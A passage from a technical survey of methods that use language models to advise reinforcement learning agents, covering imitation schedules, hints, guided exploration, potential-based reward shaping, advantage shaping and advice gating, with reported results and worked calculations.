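In a key-and-door task with colored keys, Zhou and colleagues lowered λ from 10 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations, held it at 0.1 for another 1,000 and then set it to zero. This worked, but a constant 0.1 for 2,000 iterations failed, and so did a straight decline from 10 to zero over either 1,000 or 2,000 iterations. They think the agent's policy becomes unstable when the advice disappears, and that a period of weak advice makes the change smoother. The straight declines fit this explanation, since even the slower one has λ below 0.1 for only its last 20 iterations, compared with 1,000 iterations at 0.1 in the three-stage schedule. They suggest setting i₁ to the point where the divergence stops falling and i₂ to twice that.

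*TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) sets the teacher's weight by comparing the agent's performance with that of an agent learning from rewards alone, rather than by following a preset schedule. The algorithm raises the weight only if the teacher is helping.

### Soft advice over skills

The language model in LLM4Teach picks among skills, such as "explore", "go to", "pick up", "drop" and "open". Each skill is a ready-made policy that returns one action in each state. The advice is the average of these policies, weighted by the model's probability for each skill:

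π_advisor(a | s) = Σₖ P(skill k | description of s) × πₖ(a | s).

Zhou and colleagues estimate the probability of each skill by prompting the language model repeatedly or by reading its token probabilities. Suppose the model gives "go to the red key" 60%, "go to the blue key" 30% and "explore" 10%. If both keys lie ahead, the first two skills both return "forward", so that action has a probability of at least 90%. There can therefore be much less uncertainty about the next action than about which skill to use.

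Now suppose that "left" and "right" lead to equally good doors and the agent's other three actions are useless. A soft target gives each of the two turns a probability of 0.5, while a hard target names only one of them. For a network that computes its probabilities from logits in the usual way, the KL term pushes each action's logit in proportion to the target probability minus the agent's own. An agent that starts with 0.2 on every action gets these pushes:

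| Target | Left | Right | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft (0.5 left, 0.5 right) | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Hard (left) | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The hard target discourages the right-hand door as strongly as it discourages walking into a wall. If the advisor always names the left-hand door, the agent will forget the right-hand one and have to rediscover it in a layout where the left-hand door is far away. If the advisor picks a door at random each time, the hard targets average out to the soft one, but they add noise. When the agent already gives each door a probability of 0.5, the soft target doesn't push it either way, while every hard target pushes it 0.5 towards one door and away from the other.

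The soft target also has a drawback. If an agent starts three squares from each of two doors and picks a direction at random at every step, it needs nine steps on average to reach a door, not counting turns. The reward term has to break the tie, and it can because the agent earns the reward sooner by committing to one door.

A soft target also doesn't reduce the weight of uncertain advice. If the advisor is fully uncertain and gives each of five actions a probability of 0.2, the loss pulls the agent towards random behavior with the full strength of λ. This resembles an entropy bonus, which may be harmless early in training but hinders the agent once it has learned which actions work. Entropy weighting would give this advice no weight. A developer could combine soft targets with entropy weighting by multiplying λ by one minus the scaled entropy in each state. Some methods for training language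 models already weaken imitation where the teacher is uncertain.

### How the agent corrects a confident mistake

In the colored-key task, the model sometimes suggested picking up the red key when the door was blue, although only a key of the door's own color opens it. Suppose it gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "blue" 0.1, and choosing blue is worth 0.5 more in expected return. The policy that best balances reward against the KL term then picks red with a probability p that satisfies

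λ(0.9 − p) = 0.5 × p(1 − p).

| λ | Probability of the wrong key |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0 | 0% |

The result depends on the ratio of λ to the cost of the mistake. If the wrong key costs only 0.05, because the agent can quickly swap it, the agent still picks it 83% of the time at λ = 0.1. Cheap mistakes can therefore survive until λ reaches zero. (PPO programs often rescale rewards, so these values of λ aren't directly comparable with those in the experiments.)

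To correct the advice, the agent also needs evidence that the blue key is better. With a soft target of 0.9, it tries blue about once in ten visits even at λ = 10, so it can gather this evidence. With a hard target, the best policy for any λ of 0.5 or more is to pick red every time, so the agent learns nothing about blue until λ falls below 0.5.

Another reason to lower λ is that an action that works well for the advisor can be bad for a less skilled agent. A short path between two pools of lava is best for a walker who never slips, but a clumsy beginner should go around. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) prove that for every fixed λ above zero, there is a two-step task in which the advisor earns more reward than the agent, yet a small update on the combined loss lowers the agent's reward.

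They also measured how often this kind of help backfires. They took 512 answers that a small language model gave to math problems, replaced one token in each with a larger model's preferred token, and let the small model finish. Where the two models disagreed most, the replacement turned a wrong answer right in 9.6% of cases and a right answer wrong in 9.8%.

### The 2024 experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested LLM4Teach on four key-and-door tasks in MiniGrid, with ChatGLM-turbo as the advisor. They also tested it in Habitat, a home simulator, where a robot advised by the much smaller Vicuna-7B had to drive to a table and pick up an object. The baselines included PPO alone and hierarchical reinforcement learning, which had the same ready-made skills as LLM4Teach but no language model. The table gives final success rates over 1,000 test runs per MiniGrid task and 100 runs in Habitat.

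| Task | Advisor alone | PPO alone | Skills without advisor | LLM4Teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key, one door | 100.0% | 10.1% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| With lava | 54.6% | 5.0% | 85.1% | 90.9% |
| Colored keys | 46.8% | 6.6% | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| Two exit doors | 37.2% | 1.9% | 98.0% | 93.1% |
| Habitat robot | 62% | 0% | 12% | 69% |

LLM4Teach's agent acted in these tests without the advisor that had taught it. It did far better than the advisor in the three harder grid tasks, so it must have corrected many of the advisor's mistakes. These included walking into lava, continuing to explore after finding the right key and door, and trying to pick up a second key without dropping the first. The agent's network had only 24,000 parameters, compared with 130 billion for the language model.

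The comparison with PPO alone exaggerates the language model's contribution, because PPO lacked the skills as well as the advice. The "go to" skill runs the A* search algorithm, so part of the knowledge came from a planner, as it did in Bhatta and colleagues' study. Compared with the baseline that had the same skills, LLM4Teach finished slightly behind on two of the four grid tasks. Its advantage on the grid tasks was speed. The baseline needed more than 10,000 iterations on every task, while LLM4Teach stopped using its advisor after 2,000. In Habitat, the skills alone were not enough, and the advice made a large difference. But with 100 runs, the agent's lead over its advisor there, 69% against 62%, could easily be chance.

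Zhou and colleagues compared soft with hard advice on the task with two exit doors. Agents given soft advice learned faster, with no significant difference between probabilities from repeated sampling and token probabilities. However, the researchers designed this task to show the value of soft advice, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

### How much depends on the advisor

In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Vision Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Luu and colleagues (2025) found an advantage for soft advice in LavaGap, a task with only one goal, where the agent has to pass through a gap in a strip of lava. Their advisor, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was given an image of the grid and wrote out a probability for each action. They used the same kind of loss with a fixed λ, which worked best at 0.01, and success fell as λ rose above 1. Across four MiniGrid tasks, PPO with advice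 was on average 2.56 times as sample-efficient as PPO alone.

The advisor in that study succeeded about 96% of the time. Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, tried the same method on LavaGap with Qwen3.5-27B as the advisor, which averaged a return of only 0.083 when it acted alone. The agent that imitated it ended with a return of zero. PPO without advice reached 0.945, so imitating a bad advisor had prevented the agent from learning a task it could learn by itself.

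In Bonetta and colleagues' own method, SAGE, the agent queries the advisor at only some steps, follows its advice at those steps, and adds the advised actions to an imitation loss. SAGE hurt performance less on LavaGap (0.688). On CardMaze, a game in which the agent must match card suits five times in a row, PPO alone scored 0.007 and the advisor scored 0, but the agent trained with SAGE reached the maximum of 1 without the advisor's help.

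When Bonetta and colleagues removed the imitation loss but still had the agent take the advised actions, its CardMaze score fell to zero. On LavaGap, the agent scored zero without the loss even when the advisor was perfect. This supports the suspicion about the BERT studies that an agent can follow good advice throughout training without learning from it. The test is somewhat harsher than ordinary mixing, though, because SAGE also excludes advised steps from PPO's policy update, so without the imitation loss those steps could only train the critic.

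One refinement is to imitate an advised action more strongly when it seems to raise the agent's own expected reward. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a small language model this way, and it solved 78.4% of held-out mathematics problems, compared with 73.2% for the better of two plain imitation methods. Bonetta and colleagues found no consistent benefit in their games. The results may differ because of how often the learner succeeds at the start. The language model solved 56.6% of the problems before training, so its rewards were informative from the beginning, whereas an agent that has never reached the goal has no basis for judging which advice helps.

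### Advice as an extra observation

Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, leave the loss unchanged and give the advice to the agent as an input. The agent receives

o′ = (o, h, h_avail),

where o is the normal observation, h is the suggested action, and h_avail is 1 if there is a suggestion and 0 if there isn't. PPO then learns what to do with the hint, as it does with any other part of the observation.

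This lets the agent learn when to ignore the advisor. If the advisor always confuses left and right in some recognizable situation, the agent can learn to do the opposite of what the advisor suggests. But an untrained agent has no reason to follow a hint. It has to receive some rewards before it can learn that hints are useful, which is difficult when rewards are rare.

Jain and Grossmann gave Llama 3 70B the mission, the last five actions and a text map of the grid. They judged 30 of its suggestions by hand and found 73% of them optimal. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 88%. They then trained agents on three tasks from BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written missions. The table gives the final success rates of agents that received a hint every fifth step.

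| Task | No hints | Language-model hints | Perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Go to a given door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

In the easiest task, hints cut the time to reach 50% success from 1.08 million frames to 120,000. In the hardest task, they raised final success by 12 points, but most of this gain disappeared when hints came only every tenth step (18.9%). Even with perfect hints, the agent failed more than half the time, as one would expect if it must first learn to rely on them.

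Some of the gain may also come from the mission text, which specified the object to pick up. The language model had this information, but the agents in the table did not receive the text. When Jain and Grossmann gave it to the agents too, success on the hardest task was 15.9% without hints and 20.4% with them, a much smaller gap.

### Advice that changes only how the agent explores

*LLM-Explorer* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a more limited role. Its main experiments use the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each action and normally takes the one with the highest value. With probability ε, the DQN instead explores by picking an action at random, with all actions equally likely. LLM-Explorer replaces these equal probabilities with ones from a language model.

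After each episode, the language model receives a description of the game, the total reward and a sample of 100 actions, and it summarizes how the agent is doing. A second prompt has the model turn the summary into a probability for each action in the next episode. The model gets no information about which states the agent was in. DQN can learn from actions chosen by any rule, so choosing actions with these probabilities doesn't cause the mismatch that mixing causes in PPO.

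ε starts at 1, so at first the language model's distribution determines every action. ε then shrinks by a factor of 0.99999 per step to a minimum of 0.1, which it reaches after about 230,000 steps.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games with three random seeds each. Scores improved in 13 games and fell slightly in two. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human 100, the mean score rose from 14.27 to 19.59, a gain of 37%, and the median rose by 14%.

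One game, Freeway, accounts for about 65% of the total gain. The player has to cross a busy road and can move up, move down or wait. Uniformly random moves mostly cancel out, while a preference for "up" gets the player across, and the score rose from 17.75 to 69.71. The mean gain over the other 14 games is about 14%. Using the stronger GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini lowered the score in all three games where Hao and colleagues compared them.

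### After training, and when the advisor is wrong

| Method | Is the advisor needed after training? | What happens when it is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4Teach | No | The agent copies the mistake, then corrects it as λ falls, provided it still tries the alternative |
| Hints as observations | Possibly | The agent can learn to ignore or reverse mistakes that it can recognize |
| LLM-Explorer | No | The agent wastes some exploration, but its learned values still come from real rewards |

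Jain and Grossmann's agent gets a hint at only one step in five, so it practices acting without one, but never for more than four steps in a row. They report no test with the hints switched off completely. A developer who wants to remove the advisor could make hints rarer during training until the agent no longer needs them, which would resemble the falling λ in LLM4Teach.

Bad advice does the least harm in LLM-Explorer, because a poor distribution lasts for one episode and affects only the exploratory moves. But the same distribution applies to every state in the episode, so it can't favor picking up the key in one place and opening the door in another. LLM4Teach can train the agent to act differently in different states from the first update, before the agent has received any reward, which is also why a bad advisor can do the most harm there.

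## Turning advice into shaped rewards

Advice can also reach the agent through its rewards. A program turns the advisor's judgment of each situation into extra reward, which can speed up learning by arriving long before the agent reaches the goal. But rewards also define the task, so a badly designed reward can teach the agent to do something other than what was intended.

### Rewards for standing still

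Kwon and colleagues largely avoided this problem, because GPT-3 judged whole episodes and most of their tasks lasted a single step. Later systems gave rewards at every step. In Motif, a language model compared written descriptions of pairs of situations, and the agent received an extra reward learned from the model's preferences. In Text2Reward and Eureka, the language model wrote the reward function as code, which Eureka improved by an evolutionary search over many candidates. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) points out that none of these methods guarantees that the best policy under the new rewards is also the best policy for the original task.

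Suppose the advisor scores every state of the key-and-door puzzle from 0 to 1, and the agent receives the score as a reward at each step. An agent that waits ten steps beside the goal, in a state scored 1, receives a total of 10. Moving to the goal gives a reward of less than 1 and ends the episode, so the agent maximizes its reward by standing beside the goal until time runs out.

Wang and colleagues observed this kind of loitering on the 8×8 Door Key grid. One reward function written by a language model gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. Fifty such steps give more reward than reaching the goal, and the agent learned to walk in circles, with a success rate of about 5%. Wang and colleagues tried to detect such cases automatically by flagging any reward function with a mean shaped reward above 0.5 and a success rate below 20%. But the rule seems to raise false alarms. In reruns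 with three seeds, removing it made little difference on Door Key (95% success against 93%) and raised success on another task from 71% to 100%.

Warning the language model about common faults may work nearly as well as diagnosing its specific mistakes. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the results of each trial run and asked for a better reward function, agents reached 68.6% success on Door Key. Adding a standard list of common faults raised this to 87.6%, and adding a diagnosis of the particular fault raised it to 97.6%. With ten seeds, neither increase by itself can be clearly distinguished from chance.

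### Rewarding the change in score

Loitering pays because the reward depends on where the agent is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made it depend on how the score changes. Let Φ(s) be the potential function, a score for each state. Potential-based shaping adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the environment's reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′.

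With γ = 0.99, an agent that waits in a state scored 1 now receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per step, so it loses 0.1 over ten steps instead of gaining 10. It also loses reward by moving back and forth between states. Moving from a state scored 0.3 to one scored 0.6 gives 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.294, and moving back gives 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.303, for a total of −0.009.

The same cancellation proves that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

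[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each step adds a score that the next step subtracts, so only the first and last scores remain. For an episode of T steps, the shaped return is therefore

G_shaped = G − Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T).

If the last score is zero, shaping lowers the return by Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The same is true from any later state s, where all five actions lose Φ(s), so the best action remains the best even if the scores are wrong.

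Ng and colleagues also show that no other change to the reward, apart from a positive linear transformation, is safe without more knowledge of the environment. Any other added reward can make a worse policy look best. They trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that lacked the safe form.

The proof depends on four conditions:

- The agent still receives the environment's own reward, and F comes on top of it.
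- F uses the same γ as the agent's return.
- The score that one step adds is the score that the next step subtracts. A language model may score the same state differently when asked twice, so the program should store each score and reuse it.
- The score is zero when an episode ends. In a task that never ends, it's enough that the scores are bounded and γ is below 1, because γᵀ then shrinks the last term to nothing.

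The last condition is easy to overlook. If an episode can end in a hole beside the goal, and the advisor scores that position 0.9 because the goal is close, an agent that falls in after ten steps keeps a bonus of 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9, or 0.81, despite failing. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) states that the guarantee still holds if the potential function changes during training, so a developer can improve the scores as the agent explores.

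### The optimum is safe, but the speed isn't

If Φ(s) were exactly the highest return the agent could expect from s, the best action in every state would have an expected shaped reward of zero, and every worse action would have a negative one. The agent could then find the best action by looking one step ahead. Real scores are never this accurate, and inaccurate ones can lead the agent away from the parts of the grid it needs to explore.

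Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding shaping rewards produces the same updates as adding the potential to the agent's initial value estimates. The advisor's scores therefore act as a first guess, which experience gradually corrects. A bad guess takes longer to correct, especially if the agent almost never reaches the goal and so has little experience to learn from. Even though shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in theory, the agent may not find it within its training budget.

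### Scores from repeated rankings

Potential-based shaping still needs a score for every state. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gets these scores by asking language models to compare states, which is easier than scoring each one directly. Müller and Kudenko cite a later comparison by Klissarov and colleagues in which asking a model for numerical scores missed the nuances of complex environments, and learning a reward from its preferences worked best.

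The method has four steps. First, a program samples pairs of consecutive states from the environment. Then a language model, given a description of the task and a worked example, judges whether the move from one state to the next was good. It can judge each pair several times. Next, a small network learns a score σ(s) for every state from these answers. Finally, the agent trains with the reward

r = σ(s′) − σ(s).

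The network learns its scores through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one state ranks above the other:

P(b above a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(σ(b) − σ(a)))).

Suppose the language model ranks b above a in a share c of its answers. For one isolated pair, the best fit makes the predicted probability equal to c, so the difference between the scores is

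σ(b) − σ(a) = ln(c / (1 − c)).

This is 0 if the answers split evenly, 0.41 at 60% agreement and 2.20 at 90%, so disagreement shrinks the reward. Entropy-weighted mixing also reduces the influence of uncertain advice, but here no separate weight is needed because fitting the scores already reduces it.

With only one answer per pair, c is always 0 or 1. A larger difference between the two scores then always fits better, so training keeps pushing them apart for as long as it runs. The network can still learn some uncertainty from contradictory answers about similar pairs, but measuring the agreement rate for a particular pair requires the model to judge it more than once.

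The score difference also measures how sure the language model is rather than how much the move matters. If the model is 90% consistent about both a step towards the key and opening the door, each move earns 2.20 in isolation, although the door is much closer to the end of the task.

In a real data set, the pairs are not isolated. The agent can often return to a state by another route, and the score differences around such a loop must add up to zero, so a wrong ranking has to compete with the rankings around it. This probably explains why the fitted scores ranked states more accurately than the answers they came from. Lin and colleagues measured both on 1,000 pairs from each of three grid tasks:

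| Language model | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, answers | 69% | 54% | 58% |
| Llama-3 8B, fitted scores | 77% | 55% | 66% |
| Mixtral, answers | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Mixtral, fitted scores | 89% | 74% | 66% |
| Llama-3 70B, answers | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| Llama-3 70B, fitted scores | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4, answers | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4, fitted scores | 100% | 98% | 99% |

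When the language model gave one answer per pair, agents trained on rankings from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B learned faster and earned higher final rewards than agents that received the score itself as a reward. In the two tasks with locked doors, they also did at least as well as agents trained on the environment's own reward. Agents did not learn those two tasks with any method when the rankings came from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B.

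The results were weaker on three simulated control tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator: balancing a pole, reaching with an arm and hopping on one leg. The new reward mostly matched the alternatives or did slightly better. With the weaker language models, the plain score sometimes worked better. On the hopping task, Lin and colleagues blame their prompt, which asked the model to compare the hopper's speed in two consecutive states. With the weaker models, this pushed the hopper to keep speeding up, although it only had to move forward without falling.

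Asking Mixtral five times per pair gave the fastest learning and highest rewards in every task where Lin and colleagues tried it, with the largest gain in the grid with one locked door. At least some of Mixtral's mistakes must therefore have varied between answers. The extra answers require more calls to the language model, but only before training. Ten answers for each of the 6,000 pairs in the largest grid task would take 60,000 calls. The small network can then score states for any number of training runs without the language model.

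### Ten answers at 60% accuracy

To find out how accurate the rankings need to be, Lin and colleagues took correct rankings for the grid with two locked doors and reversed some at random. They repeated this on separate copies of the data to imitate asking each question several times. When the answers were 60% accurate, the agent's average return was zero with one answer per pair and almost optimal with ten.

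This works better than a simple majority vote would. If ten independent answers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right for only about 73% of pairs, counting a tie as half right. Much of the remaining improvement probably came from the scoring network, which averages errors over similar states as well as over repeated answers.

But the errors in this test were independent, whereas a real model may repeat the same mistake. A model with 60% accuracy might have a 60% chance of ranking any pair correctly on each attempt, and ten answers per pair would then help a great deal. It might instead always rank 60% of the pairs correctly and always get the other 40% wrong. Ten answers would then not help at all, because they would agree fully on every pair and the wrong rankings would produce rewards as large as the right ones. Like the others, this measure of uncertainty doesn't detect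 consistent errors. The test also used only three seeds.

### When the score replaces the reward

The proof for potential-based shaping doesn't cover Lin and colleagues' reward, though the two look similar. The agent doesn't receive the environment's reward, the formula has no discount factor γ, and the final score isn't set to zero.

Meeting the last two conditions wouldn't help, because without the environment's reward, G is zero for every policy. The shaped return would then be −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did, so every policy would be optimal, including doing nothing. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that shaping preserves the task defined by the environment's reward.

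Without discounting, the method's rewards over an episode add up to σ(s_T) − σ(s₀), so the agent does best to finish in the state with the highest score. If that state is the goal, the agent learns the right task. But if the advisor gives 2.0 to standing at the locked door without the key and 1.8 to reaching the goal, the best policy is to stop at the door. Proper shaping would subtract the 2.0 when the episode ended, leaving the agent with a reward only if it reached the goal.

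A sum of rewards that depends only on the final state also gives the agent no incentive to finish quickly. Lin and colleagues found that both their reward and the plain score needed a penalty for each step, or a discount, to prevent reward exploitation. Their reward was less sensitive than the plain score to the size of the penalty, and an ordinary discount of 0.99 worked well. Müller and Kudenko also note that the method can learn suboptimal policies because it is not potential-based. The method is better understood as a way to learn a reward where none exists than as a safe way to speed up learning from an existing one.

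*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the environment's reward but deliberately gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The method builds a list of milestones for each task from its description and one successful expert run. A language model then judges which milestone the agent has reached, which gives the state a score, Φ(s). The shaping reward is the change in this score, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but the method sums later rewards with a smaller discount, γρ, where ρ is below 1. As a result, the intermediate scores no longer cancel, and the score k steps ahead keeps a weight of γᵏ(1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹. Two episodes with the same outcome can therefore earn different returns if one made progress sooner.

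The agents here were themselves language models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, acting in text-based household and science tasks. In all six comparisons, the method raised success by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points over training on the final outcome alone. Seven newer open models picked the more advanced of two situations in 80% to 98% of cases. One of them, with only 7 billion parameters, was right 93% of the time on household tasks and 97% on science tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because Zhao and colleagues removed near-ties from the household test, while Lin and colleagues' pairs were only one move apart.

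### A separate score for each agent

When several agents share a reward, one can make a useful move while another makes a mistake, and then there is no clear way to rank the situation as a whole. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) have the language model judge each transition once for each agent, from that agent's point of view. They fit separate scores from these judgments, though agents with the same role can share a scoring network. They also prompt the model to assume that teammates will do their best, so that an agent doesn't earn rewards for making up for a lazy partner.

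In one test, two agents had to press two switches to unlock a door. With GPT-4o's rankings, they reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps and learned faster than teams with the usual shared or hand-written rewards. Llama-3.1 8B's rankings didn't produce a useful policy. The agents learned more slowly with rankings from a compressed Llama-3.1 70B, but they reached the best possible return when the model was asked twice about each pair.

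A stronger language model wasn't always a better judge. In a game where five pistons roll a ball to the left, GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics, and agents learned faster from either Llama model than from GPT-4o. In a rescue task, agents learned slightly faster from GPT-4o than from a ranking rule written by people. The rule always sent one agent first to the rubble that blocked a passage, even when it made sense to clear a harmless piece on the way. Each result comes from three seeds.

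The rewards may not cancel when an agent stays still, because the formula makes an exception and gives it zero even if the situation changes around it. Under this formula, a piston could stay still while the ball rolled back, lose nothing, and then earn a reward for pushing it forward again, though Lin and colleagues don't report such behavior.

### Wrong scores with the true reward in place

Hounwanou and colleagues apply the 1999 proof to a language model that both plans subgoals and scores progress towards them. If g is the current subgoal, the shaping reward is

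F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

They argue that this leaves the best policies unchanged however wrong the scores are, as long as the scores are bounded. The general argument is right, but this formula doesn't quite meet its conditions. Suppose the agent picks up the key, and the new state scores 1 for "get the key" but 0.2 for the next subgoal, "open the door". The step that reaches the key adds 1, but the next step subtracts only 0.2. After discounting, the agent keeps about 0.79 for changing subgoals. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal in both steps would restore the cancellation.

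Hounwanou and colleagues checked the result numerically on a task with three states and no changes of subgoal, so the check couldn't reveal this problem. The best policy stayed the best under all four sets of scores they tried, including some 10 to 20 times as large as the task's reward. But their figures show that the final state kept its score. With a score of 1 in every state, the value of the best policy fell from 0.9 to 0.71. With a final score of zero, it would have been −0.1. Keeping the final score did no harm in the four tests, but a score of −20 in the final state and zero elsewhere would make finishing worth −15.3, which is worse than the −1 for refusing to move.

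Their test on a 6×6 Door Key grid left out shaping, because scoring states at every step with a 14-billion-parameter model would have taken weeks on their hardware. It covered only the subgoals, which failed. The language model proposed steps such as "Turn left to face east again", which the program that checked for completed subgoals didn't recognize, so no agent got past its first subgoal. Agents with subgoals succeeded 9.3% of the time and agents without them 28.1%, but each group had only three short runs, and the margins of error were wide and overlapped.

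Müller and Kudenko provide much better evidence that shaping tolerates bad advice. They replaced the text-only advisor with small vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and asked them which of two camera images was closer to the goal. No program is then needed to describe each state in words. A network learns scores from the answers, and another function keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, so that reaching the goal is always rewarded. The potential is zero at the end of an episode. As the agent reaches new situations, the model compares more images and the network updates its scores.

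The tests covered seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. Agents learned faster with the method than with the environment's reward alone on the five tasks where the vision-language model was more accurate than chance, and slightly faster on the other two. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score itself as a reward, interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch, even when combined with the environment's reward. On the button task, potential-based shaping also beat a detailed reward function designed by people.

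The vision-language models were often barely better than chance. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same position. The model used for four of the tasks also chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons. This bias is the kind of consistent error that Lin and colleagues' synthetic test left out.

When the images are shown in both orders, this error produces contradictory answers. On the window-opening task, the model was right in only 54.7% of 10,000 comparisons, which covered every pair of 100 images in both orders. When it chose the second image both times, one answer was right and the other wrong. Any accuracy above the 49.5% baseline must therefore come from pairs where it chose the same image in both orders. Each such pair includes one choice of the first image, and the model chose the first image only 639 times. There were therefore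 at most 639 such pairs, and it must have been right on at least nine in ten of them to reach 54.7%. During training, the images appear in random order, so the contradictory answers largely cancel, leaving the reliable ones. This probably explains why the agent learned quickly from such poor labels.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a program of known accuracy on a door-opening task and ran each setting 20 times. Agents learned clearly faster at 60% accuracy and above. Below 50%, they tended to do worse at first than agents without shaping rewards, because the rewards led them away from the goal. Even when every label was wrong, they learned the task and eventually overtook the agents without shaping, perhaps because any shaping reward made them explore more. If the learned score had been their only reward, labels that were always wrong would have rewarded them for doing the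 opposite of the task.

### Shaping the advantage instead

In *MIRA*, the language model's advice enters at a later point. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *MIRA*, leave the reward alone and change the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action was than expected. Since these estimates are close to zero when rewards are rare, Nourzad and Joe-Wong replace them with

Ã = ηA + ξU,

where A is the usual advantage and U measures how closely the action matches a stored plan. The plans come from a memory of subgoals and short action sequences, which the language model fills before training and the agent extends with its own best episodes.

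U is the product of four numbers: the confidence in the stored plan, its estimated reward, how well its subgoal matches the current one, and how closely the agent's move follows it. A plan with half the confidence therefore has half the influence. For suggestions that arrive during training, confidence comes from token probabilities or, if those aren't available, from agreement between several samples. The agent discards any suggestion whose confidence is below a threshold. Nourzad and Joe-Wong acknowledge that some wrong suggestions with high confidence get through.

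The advice term doesn't cancel out in this method, so a bad plan can push the agent towards a bad action. Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.1 but closely follows a stored plan, with U = 0.36. With η = 1 and ξ = 0.5, the combined value is +0.08, and PPO makes the bad action more likely. Once ξ falls below about 0.28, the combined value becomes negative and PPO makes the action less likely. Lowering ξ to zero during training therefore protects against bad plans. A shorter paper by the same researchers, *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, says the guarantees are preserved because the reward is unchanged, but that alone isn't enough, because a fixed ξ would continue to bias the updates.

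On a Door Key task with added distractions, the agent made about 30 calls to the language model per run and ended with about the same return as LLM4Teach, which made more than 500. LLM4Teach learned faster at first. So did a method that used language-model plans for potential-based shaping, but it leveled off at a lower return, even though such shaping is guaranteed not to change the best policy. On FrozenLake, a grid with a slippery surface and holes, PPO without advice eventually caught up, as expected if the advice mainly speeds up learning.

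The quality of the stored plans still mattered. Plans from Gemma 3 27B included a door check after every pickup, which wasted steps and led to poor results. In a separate test, Nourzad and Joe-Wong switched to a less reliable advisor late in training and turned off the confidence filter. Learning slowed and the final return fell slightly, but performance didn't collapse, because by then the advice carried little weight and the agent's memory already held plans that worked.

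## Deciding when to ask for advice and when to act on it

Filters such as MIRA's confidence threshold apply only after the agent has called the language model. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) uses separate rules for requesting advice and acting on it. A reply can be informative even if the suggested action is too risky to take, and a suggestion from an earlier call can still be worth following when a new call would add little.

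The agent has less information when it decides whether to ask for advice than when it decides whether to follow it. It can measure its own uncertainty at any time, but it usually learns how uncertain the advisor is only from the reply. A query gate, the rule that decides whether to ask, must therefore use the agent's uncertainty or a prediction of what the advisor will say. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's entropy weighting has no query gate, because BERT gives advice at every step.

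### Four combinations of confidence

| | Advisor sure | Advisor unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sure | Don't ask. If a reply is already available and disagrees, compare the expected rewards of the two actions before switching | Don't ask, and ignore any reply that is already available |
| Agent unsure | Ask, and follow the advice if it passes a check | Ask at most once, then explore, preferring moves that the agent can undo |

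An uncertain agent can't know before asking whether the advisor will also be uncertain, but it can learn to predict this from earlier replies. For example, if the advisor has usually been uncertain near locked doors, the agent should save its queries for other places.

When the agent and the language model are both sure and disagree, at least one of them is overconfident. The agent's choice should normally win late in training, when its confidence rests on thousands of rewards, but early on that confidence may rest on very little evidence. The unaided Frogger agent in Tasrin and colleagues' study learned to stand still. An agent that is sure of a bad habit like this will never ask for advice if it asks only when uncertain. Asking at a small random share of confident steps could catch the problem with few extra queries.

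### Advice under a budget

The first gates rationed advice from one trained agent to another. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, let a teacher tell a student which action to take a fixed number of times, and they compared four ways to spend this budget:

- Early advising uses it up in the first states the student meets.
- Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters.
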